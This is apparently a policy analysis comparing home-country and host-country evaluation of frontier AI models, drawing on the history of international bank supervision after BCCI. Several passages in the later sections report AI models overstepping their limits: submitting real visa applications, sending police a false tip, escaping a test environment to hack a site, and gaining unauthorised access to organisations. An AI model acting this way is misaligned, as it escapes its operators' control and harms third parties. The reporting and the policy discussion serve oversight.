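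Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, did much to end the secrecy. He had been investigating BCCI since 1989 and had obtained some of the audit reports by late 1990. His office alerted the Federal Reserve, which opened a formal investigation in January 1991. In March the Bank of England ordered a special investigation by Price Waterhouse. The draft report arrived on 22 June according to Kerry and Brown, or 24 June according to the BIS study, and described large-scale fraud by many people inside and outside the bank. The Bank of England also had reason to expect criminal charges in New York within weeks, which would have caused a run on BCCI in any case.

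The closure was well coordinated, at least among the main authorities. On 5 July 1991 the supervisors in Luxembourg and London went to court to take control of BCCI S.A., the Governor of the Cayman Islands appointed a receiver for BCCI Overseas, and state officials seized the bank's offices in New York and California. Luxembourg then asked the other countries with branches of BCCI S.A. to take consistent action. Some banks that traded currencies with BCCI still suffered the same kind of loss as Herstatt's trading partners had in 1974. The BIS study found only a few such cases, but the amounts were not small.

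BCCI's liquidators at first expected to return less than ten cents in the dollar to creditors, or thirty to forty cents if Abu Dhabi contributed. In Britain the deposit protection scheme would give most depositors about 75% of their money, according to *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI* (Major, 1993). American law would normally have given creditors of BCCI's American branches first claim on everything the bank owned in the country, whereas British and Luxembourg law treated the bank's creditors worldwide as one group. A depositor's losses could therefore depend on which country's office held the account.

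Bingham wrote that one could only speculate about how much an earlier closure would have saved. Nelson argued that more people might have lost money, because BCCI had once been larger, with gross assets of up to $23.5 billion compared with $16 billion at the end. But those figures measure the bank's size, not the shortfall in its accounts, and an earlier closure would at least have spared the people who became depositors later.

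### The four standards

The Basel Committee published its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) a year after BCCI's closure. Members now expected each other to observe these rules, whereas the Concordat had only recommended good practice. The rules still had no legal force, but they made the host country's task much clearer. The 1983 Concordat had allowed a host to act if it considered the home authority's supervision inadequate, but now the host was expected to find out whether that supervision was adequate before it let the bank in.

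The first standard is that every international bank should have a home authority that "capably performs consolidated supervision". The Committee specified that this authority must receive financial information on the bank's worldwide business and satisfy itself, by inspection or other means, that the information is reliable. It must also be able to prevent corporate structures that obstruct supervision, and to stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries. Luxembourg could not have met these conditions for BCCI, because it could not get access to the records in London.

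The second standard requires both the home and the host authority to consent before a bank opens a foreign office. They must also consider whether the Concordat's usual division of work suits the case. If the bank's management is based somewhere unexpected, or its structure later changes, an authority that finds the usual division unsuitable must raise the matter with the other and agree on who should take the lead. If it does nothing, the Committee treats it as having accepted its responsibilities under the Concordat. Britain and Luxembourg went for years without such an agreement over BCCI.

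Under the third standard, a home authority should have the right to gather information from its banks' offices abroad. The home and host authorities should agree on this before either consents to a new office. The Committee had issued a supplement in 1990 on the wider exchange of information among supervisors, but it set no similar standard for that exchange because it thought it still had to be handled case by case.

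The fourth standard covers what a host can do if the others are not met. If the home authority is unable or unwilling to fix the problem, the host should keep the bank out, or it can admit the bank on restrictive terms if it supervises the local offices itself. A host can no longer accept a badly supervised bank and leave the supervision to someone else, which is roughly what the Bank of England did with BCCI when it restricted the bank's growth without ever taking charge.

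To judge a home authority, the host should look at its legal powers, its administrative practices and the two authorities' past dealings. It should give credit to an authority that is actively working to meet the standards. The host applies these tests to the supervisor, separately from any test of the bank. A country that relied on another's AI evaluations would similarly need to assess the evaluation body, because a favourable result means little if that body lacked the access or skill to find a problem.

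*Strengthening the Framework for Supervising International Banks* (1994), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, described the standards as fairly general and noted that supervisors knew too little about whether their counterparts followed them. GAO recommended reviews by teams of supervisors from other countries, which the British government had also supported after Bingham's report. Duncan Alford's *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992) was more critical, arguing that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The Basel Committee itself soon recognised practical difficulties, and its report *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), written jointly with supervisors from offshore centres, made 29 recommendations for dealing with them. Supervisors from 140 countries later endorsed that report, according to the Committee's history.

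### How the rules became law

The United States acted before the Basel Committee did. The Federal Reserve drafted a bill in spring 1991, and a Senate committee held a hearing on it in May, about six weeks before BCCI closed. William Taylor, a senior Federal Reserve official, cited BCCI as an example, testifying that unlike virtually any other major international bank, it had no comprehensive supervision in its home country.

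Congress passed the bill later that year as the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Before a foreign bank can open a branch in the United States, the Federal Reserve must determine that the bank's home authority supervises it comprehensively and on a consolidated basis. The bank must also agree to give American supervisors the information they want. The Federal Reserve can examine any of the bank's American offices, and federal regulators can end its American business if it breaks the law or acts unsafely. The Act also brought state-licensed branches of foreign banks, which BCCI had used, under federal scrutiny.

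GAO considered this test stricter than the Basel one, because the Minimum Standards let a host admit a bank without consolidated supervision if the host took on the work itself. Kerry and Brown thought the test did not go far enough, because a bank with a single supervisor in a lax financial centre could still get in. Much therefore depends on how strictly the Federal Reserve interprets "comprehensive". The Act at least requires the Federal Reserve to make a decision about the home authority, which the Concordat had left to each host's discretion.

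The European Union addressed the problem by restricting where a bank could put its head office. Its 1989 banking directive already called for a bank's head office to be in the same member state as its registered office, as the extract on EUR-Lex shows, but only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose and is not binding by itself. Bingham recommended making this recital binding, along with another that discouraged banks from choosing a country to escape stricter supervision elsewhere.

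The directive of June 1995 adopted the first proposal. According to Parltrack's summary, the directive's provisions include the head office rule and a requirement that a group's structure be transparent enough for supervisors to monitor the bank. The British regulator's glossary still calls it the "Post-BCCI Directive". Member states had until July 1996 to implement it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1995/26* (1995). In the text reproduced by Lexploria, the passage on banks that choose a lenient country stayed in the recitals. This is probably because a bank's motive is much harder to prove than where its head office is.

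Under the new rule, BCCI could not have had its registered office in Luxembourg while its head office was in London. The rule would not have applied to the Cayman half of the group, or stopped the managers from moving everything to Abu Dhabi. But within the EU it settled which state was a bank's home. The same question can arise with an AI developer that is registered in one country and run from another.

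### Whether the 1983 rules failed or went unused

The Basel Committee considered its principles sound but said in 1992 that supervisors needed to make a greater effort to put them into practice. GAO likewise found that supervisors had not fully carried out the Committee's calls for consolidated supervision, a capable lead supervisor and the ready sharing of information. Bingham did not ask for a radical change to the international framework.

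Good evidence supports this view on the host side. The 1983 text set out what a host should do about a bank with inadequate home supervision, and the Bank of England had known for years that BCCI was such a bank. The Bank of England had legal powers but hesitated to use them. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Bingham wrote that it had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act". He also concluded that it had not pursued the truth "with the rigour that BCCI's market reputation justified".

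Laifer (1992), in *Putting the Super Back in the Supervision of International Banking, Post-BCCI*, put more of the blame on the text of the 1983 Concordat. For groups like BCCI, headed by a holding company with banks in several countries, the Concordat asked supervisors only to coordinate and did not provide for a lead supervisor. Luxembourg cited the Concordat to justify the college, so the supervisors arguably did apply the rules, though late and reluctantly, and the resulting committee had no one in charge. Terence Higgins, a Conservative MP, argued in the Commons debate that the losses would have been far smaller if the authorities had refused this special arrangement and insisted on a single lead regulator.

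John Major, the British prime minister, rejected both explanations in January 1993, when he blamed the collapse on "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" rather than poor regulation. The fraud explains the losses, and it deceived auditors and supervisors for years. But it does not explain why supervisors accepted the structure that helped to hide it, since Heimann had objected to that structure in the 1970s without knowing about any fraud.

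The two criticisms of the supervisors are compatible. Britain could have acted under the 1983 text, so the gap that Laifer identified did not make the outcome inevitable. But the text also made it easy for each authority to wait for another, because its starting point was a presumption that the others were doing their job, and it set no deadline for checking. The Committee may have called its principles sound, but in 1992 it changed this part of them. A host authority now had to make a decision about the home authority before admitting a bank, and an authority that stayed silent accepted its share of the responsibility.

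## The case for evaluation by the developer's home country

Under the 1992 banking standards, host countries were supposed to check a bank's home authority before letting the bank in. The simplest arrangement for frontier AI would drop that check. The home country would test each model once, and every other country would rely on the result. The United States comes closest to this arrangement, although its officials have mainly insisted on being the first to test, which leaves room for other countries to test later.

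### What a home government can do that others cannot

A developer's managers, engineers and records are normally in its home country. Courts there can order the company to hand over documents, officials can question its staff, and the legislature can make testing compulsory without another state's consent. Even if the weights are stored abroad, the home government can give orders to the company that controls them. Another country can threaten to keep the model off its market, but that threat is weak if the company can do without the market, and it gives the country little influence over a model not yet offered there. The home government can also step in during training, when a serious flaw is probably easier to fix than just before launch.

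Tests of hacking and weapons abilities also draw on secret information. To judge whether a model could attack a power grid, for example, testers may need to know about weaknesses that the grid's operator has not yet repaired. A government can share this information with its own cleared staff at much less risk than with a foreign evaluation body. But this is an argument for testing by a country with large intelligence services, and the United States has those as well as most frontier developers. If the leading developer were based in a small country, the same argument might support testing by a different country.

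A single evaluation also avoids the delay or extra staff that several would require of the developer, and it leaves fewer copies of an unreleased model to steal. For example, if each site had a hypothetical 2% chance of losing the model, the chance that at least one of four separate sites would lose it is nearly 8%. The theft argument is weaker if foreign testers work through an interface that the developer controls, since they could then misuse the model but not steal it.

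### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about protecting American computer systems from attack. Its third section, on frontier models, provides for a classified test and a voluntary arrangement that gives the government early access.

The test is a benchmarking process that agencies use to compare the "advanced cyber capabilities" of different models. The order gave three agencies 60 days to develop it: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models reach it, after consulting the National Cyber Director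 in the White House, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, the parent of the civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role.

Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let the partners use the model for defence, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

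In the order's text, the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) described them as coming before publication. The public may get the model later, and the order doesn't specify how much time can pass between the two releases.

The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House abandoned that draft two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), also mentions concern about American competitiveness. Thirty days is about 21 working days, near the top of the range Charnock and colleagues found for outside evaluators, so it is fairly generous by current standards. The dispute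 also supports the argument about delay, since companies that would not accept 90 days for one government are unlikely to accept 30 days for each of several in turn.

Under its final clause, the section cannot be read to authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's analysis, concludes that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers keep control of the timing. So a developer could take part, learn that the NSA considers its model dangerous, and release it anyway. The clause limits only what officials can do under this section of the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government has other powers, such as the export controls it used in June.

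The order directs the agencies to run the benchmarking whether or not companies join the voluntary arrangement, so Breaking Defense argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part. But the order does not oblige any company to hand over an unreleased model. If a developer refused, the NSA might have to wait for the release and test the public version, with its refusals and filters in place.

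The best argument for evaluation by the developer's home country is that its government has power over the developer. In the order, the American government chose not to use most of that power.

### The duty to report incidents

The government has since asked more of developers, though mostly without legal force. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised stronger internal controls, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. The phrase "morally binding" in the title is Trump's.

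On 9 October, the White House made its first demand of AI companies that it called compulsory. Anthropic had told the government that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls the process "not optional" but sets no penalties and cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the companies.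 A company that kept quiet would risk the government's anger, but it is unclear what law it would have broken.

A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published detailed voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. They also want reports of near-misses.

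The episode shows that a home government can give a developer instructions quickly, but depends on the developer's own monitoring to find out what a model has done. On the day Anthropic came forward, the task force could tell it to inform everyone involved, inform the public and help those harmed. But the government did not know about the first application for about five months, because Anthropic itself discovered the incidents only in late September. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, and the police learned in October that it was false. In its statement, the task force also called for cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, but did not mention foreign governments.

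### Why the administration wants to test first

In September a senior official told Politico that the US reviews new models before other governments do "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also reports a practical aim of making sure that American systems are secure before partners get the model.

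The first reason is that a country may regulate its own companies, which few governments would dispute. But that authority does not show that American tests are good enough for other countries. The practical aim is more persuasive. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever tests it first gets a head start on repairing them, and a government can reasonably want that time for its own hospitals and banks. But this aim requires only that the United States get early access. Britain could test at the same time without slowing American repairs, unless its testing made a leak more likely. The White House now seems to accept at least part of this argument, since it reversed its request to withhold models from the British institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

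### The unpublished framework

The framework the order called for was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House's 3 August announcement also omitted the measures it would use and the starting date. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could ever be a trusted partner.

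Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that it covers closed models, but not open-weight ones, with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", and defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they have encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release. The security precautions fit the argument for keeping few copies of a model. They also suggest a serious process, but a foreign government cannot check whether officials follow it.

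Defenders of secrecy have a good argument for classifying the tests themselves. A published set of hacking tasks would show attackers what the NSA worries about, and a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. But the order requires only the benchmarking to be classified. The government could publish who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens if they find a danger, without revealing the tasks. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a process they know little about.

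The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on developers' money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would make the process more credible within the United States, but it would add less credibility with foreign governments because the assessors would work under contract to the American defence department.

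A government that applied the 1992 banking test to the United States could read about the home authority's legal powers in the order and would find them modest. It could not examine the authority's administrative practices, because those are described in the framework.

### Cyber capabilities and other risks

The order's benchmarking measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never reach the threshold. The leaked definition refers to national security risks, so it may be broader than the order's, but outsiders can't tell without the document.

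Supporters of home-country evaluation can reply that the order is only one part of American testing. WilmerHale notes that the order adds classified evaluation to the Commerce Department's existing agreements with developers. According to a newsletter summary, *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the tests under those agreements cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. A multi-agency group called TRAINS, overseen by the civilian testing centre, runs these tests.

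That answers much of the objection, but neither description includes loss of human control, one of the four areas on the British institute's original list. The October guidance on control incidents deals with it after something has gone wrong. The reply also makes the civilian centre more important, because the centre appears to be responsible for the biological and chemical tests that the order leaves out.

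### The independence of the US centre

In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In November the Associated Press quoted two unnamed former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

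Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story by The Information, had already described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. All this rests on unnamed sources, and there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But Cairncross's office also made the request about British testing, so one official seems to have been involved both in running the American evaluator and in deciding what a foreign one could see.

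Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a developer would find it harder to ignore a warning from the White House than one from a small office. Americans might accept some loss of independence in return. A host country benefits less, because it needs to know that trade policy or industry lobbying did not shape the result, and the president's backing does not show that.

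### China as a home country

China, the other main home of advanced developers, has relied more on mandatory rules. WilmerHale calls the American order "materially less prescriptive" than the Chinese and European regimes. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, required services able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, a company had to complete both steps before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

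These rules were not designed to protect users abroad. They focused heavily on the content that services produce, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values", and required no specific test of hacking or weapons abilities. They also applied only to services for the public in mainland China, and exempted organisations that developed a model without offering it to that public. They would have covered a foreign company serving Chinese users, but not a Chinese company that released a model only in other countries. Under these measures, China acted more as the host of its own market than as the home country of its developers.

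If every country accepted the home country's evaluation, the United States would have to accept China's assessment of Chinese models, which it shows no sign of doing. The American centre has examined Chinese models itself, even though their developers are outside its reach.

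## The case for evaluation by each country where the model is sold

When the American centre tests a Chinese model, the United States acts as a host country. Supporters of host-country evaluation think every country where a model is sold should be able to test it.

The main argument for evaluation by each host country is accountability. Suppose someone uses an American model to shut down a hospital's computers in Berlin. German voters can remove the ministers who allowed the model into the country, but they have no say over the American officials who tested it. A host government can also set the terms on which a company sells in its territory without asking any other state, as it routinely does when it requires tests of medicines and cars. If it relies on the home country's tests instead, it depends on a foreign government to run them well and share the results.

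A country can change a company's behaviour by controlling access to its market, even if it cannot inspect the company's offices. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information. Italy, a medium-sized country, got these changes by itself, although it acted after release and OpenAI changed the service rather than the model.

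### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the fullest set of host-country rules for frontier models, and the most capable models it regulates are all foreign. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they rolled back nothing already in force, which included the rules for models that had applied since August 2025.

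The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A company based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the company has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

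The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. The developer must test such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act therefore requires evaluation but normally leaves it to the developer.

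The European Commission can run its own evaluation if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of 60 independent experts, described on the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers are trying. The rules allow deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

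If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that refuses one, or withholds information or access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What happens before release and what happens after

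A company does not need the European Commission's approval to release a frontier model in the EU. Most of the Commission's powers are useful mainly after release, as the table shows.

| Stage | What the developer must do | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it | Classify the model as having systemic risk |
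| Before release | Appoint a representative and prepare documentation, including test results | Block the model in an urgent case |
| After release | Manage systemic risks, update the documentation and report serious incidents | Demand information, evaluate the model, require changes, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines |

Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that spells out the duties for systemic risk. Under the code, they give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model. The AI Office can then begin asking questions, but it usually has too little time to run its own tests before the public gets the model. The code also provides for outside evaluators, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on how independent and qualified those evaluators should be.

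The power to block a model comes from the implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page dates to 10 August 2026. The Commission can use this power before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A dangerous test result might therefore not be enough if the developer had complied with the rules.

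The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far the Commission can investigate an unreleased model, even though the developer has to notify the Commission about it. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that phrase includes a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the internet.

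### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers under the EU AI Act, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The AI Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

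In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said that the EU could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Its authority over a model depends largely on whether the model is on the EU market.

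Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Lawyers have argued that the Act does not cover the incidents because it excludes research and testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether that exclusion applies.

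The Commission does not appear to have ordered its own evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer yet. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the threat of a compulsory evaluation may be making companies more willing to answer questions. But nobody has yet shown that the EU can evaluate a frontier model against its developer's wishes.

### Chinese and South Korean rules

China's security assessment, unlike most of the EU's powers, applies before release. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, sets the pass marks. The assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The company can run these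 tests itself or hire someone else to, then files the results with the internet regulator.

Hundreds of Chinese services have completed the process, so a government can make a check before release compulsory. But checking what a chatbot says takes far fewer resources than testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The document also told companies that build on someone else's model to use one that had completed the filing. The leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China, so there is little evidence of how a foreign frontier model would do in this process.

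South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A foreign AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, for instance if it averages a million Korean users a day. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry, which foreign developers do through their representatives. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but the maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would hardly influence a frontier developer. The Act also doesn't provide for the ministry to test a model before release.

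### The British debate over a legal basis for testing

The EU has legal powers over models but few staff to use them. Britain has experienced testers at AISI but no law entitling them to access models, and its brief loss of access this autumn has added to calls for such a law. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the policy writer oliritchie, proposes a regulator to enforce commitments that developers made voluntarily in Seoul in 2024, including testing before release. Regulating developers would also be simpler than regulating users. If a model needs to resist jailbreaks, the government can ask its developer instead of thousands of businesses that use the model and cannot fix it.

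To keep developers cooperating with AISI, oliritchie proposes separating it from the regulator and strictly limiting what it passes on, but doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. As models become more dangerous, a warning from AISI could expose a company to negligence claims, so companies may become less willing to ask for its opinion. The voluntary system would then fail for the models that most need testing.

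Testing by the country where a model is sold can protect the public from harms that come through that country's own market, such as a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children. But as oliritchie points out, a British ban on an American model would not keep a pandemic out of Britain if someone abroad used the model to create one. Against the worst risks, a national test works only if the country's objection persuades the developer to change the model everywhere.

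An earlier and less ambitious proposal, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), advised the government to rely on credible foreign assurances where it could and to keep a power to act in emergencies. Britain still has no such law. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles first.

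### What foreign banks had to keep in the host country

Some bank supervisors went further than checking the home authority and required foreign banks to keep a separately funded company in the host country. The United States had earlier relied heavily on home supervisors. From 2001 the Federal Reserve excused the American holding companies of well-capitalised foreign banks from its own capital rules, because it assumed the parent bank would support them. In the 2008 financial crisis, many foreign banks needed emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, and some of their home governments struggled to support them.

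In February 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule requiring any foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches to put its American subsidiaries under a single American holding company with its own capital and liquid assets. European officials objected that this duplicated their supervision and trapped money that a bank might need elsewhere. In 2019 the EU adopted a similar requirement for large foreign banks. The Concordat was based on the assumption that home supervision would usually be enough, but the United States and the EU no longer accepted this for the biggest foreign banks.

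When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the British authorities were able to sell its British business because it was a separate company. The Californian bank had run that business as a branch until August 2022, when it created a British subsidiary because the branch had outgrown what British supervisors allow. The parent failed on a Friday. The subsidiary was not strong enough to survive alone, and the Bank of England first planned to put it into insolvency, but by Monday morning it had sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, and customers kept their deposits. The American authorities protected depositors in the United States in full, but treated those at the bank's Cayman Islands branch as ordinary unsecured creditors.

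### What a local company could hold for a model

The EU's authorised representative is a much weaker version of a local subsidiary. It holds documents, but it need not hold any money and does not control the model. A host country could instead require a local company that holds more than documents.

A host country could make the company keep a reserve or buy insurance, which is the closest equivalent to a bank's capital. Victims could then claim against assets within reach of local courts. This would work for moderate harms, such as a fraud or a damaged computer system, but no plausible reserve would cover a pandemic.

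The host country could also require the local company to serve local users from computers inside the country. Officials could then inspect records of the model's use after an incident and order the company to switch it off, without waiting for the developer abroad. The local company might also keep a copy of each version, so that testers could later check whether the developer had changed the model since its evaluation. But a copy of the weights in every host country would give thieves more targets, and the home government might forbid the export.

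Requiring the local company to hold a copy of the model also would not separate it from its parent as a capital requirement does. A bank's subsidiary can be sound while its parent is failing because the two have different assets, but a local copy of a flawed model has the same flaw as the original. For safety, the most useful thing the local company could have is probably a manager whom the host country can question and who has the authority to suspend the service there. That would help the host respond to an incident, but it would still need to test the model to find the flaw in advance.

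### The cost of delay

Suppose the home country takes 30 days to test a model, the maximum under the American order, and five host countries take 14 days each. If the developer waits for all the results before releasing the model anywhere, the delay depends heavily on how much the tests overlap.

The downside of waiting also depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a delay of *d* days.

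| Order of testing | Calculation | Delay | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home first, then hosts one at a time | 30 + (5 × 14) | 100 days | 1.9 times |
| Home first, then all hosts together | 30 + 14 | 44 days | 1.3 times |
| Home and hosts all at once | The longest test, 30 | 30 days | 1.2 times |

METR found that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the release of such a model were delayed by 100 days, developers could by then be finishing models that complete tasks of about 51 hours. Part of the evaluation might also be out of date, because users would have found better ways to get results from similar models.

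In one respect, the delay is less harmful than the growth figures suggest. If every release were delayed by 100 days, users would always be 100 days behind the newest model, but public models would still improve at the same rate. The delay would not put any developer behind a competitor that followed the same rules. It would do more harm if some developers avoided it, for example by publishing their models' weights without waiting, because defenders would then be using older models than attackers.

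Host countries have little reason to test one after another unless the developer can support only one evaluation at a time. Testing in all countries at once is fastest, but it removes the head start on repairs that Washington wants. If the home country tests first and the hosts then test together, the head start is preserved and the process takes only 14 days longer. But the hosts would have to agree on a start date, and nobody can compel them to.

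### Duplication, scarce testers and small markets

A country where a model is sold has a better reason to run tests that depend on local conditions than to repeat another country's tests. It might test whether safeguards hold in Korean, for example, or whether the model can attack software that only German hospitals use. The model's abilities are the same everywhere, so much of what five countries would test is identical, and repeating a test mainly checks the first tester's work. A country that ran only the local tests would need much less of the developer's time.

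There may not be enough testers for every country to have a complete evaluation body. In the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees models for the whole EU, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That may rule out many of the most skilled people, since many of them have worked for developers. A small country that tried to build a complete evaluation body would be competing for the same people.

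Developers can also respond to a country's demanding requirements by not releasing their models there. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handled images as well as text from the EU, because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. A company willing to withhold models from a market of about 450 million people could easily skip a country of five million. People there would lose official access to a useful product, and might still use it through a foreign account, without any local safeguards.

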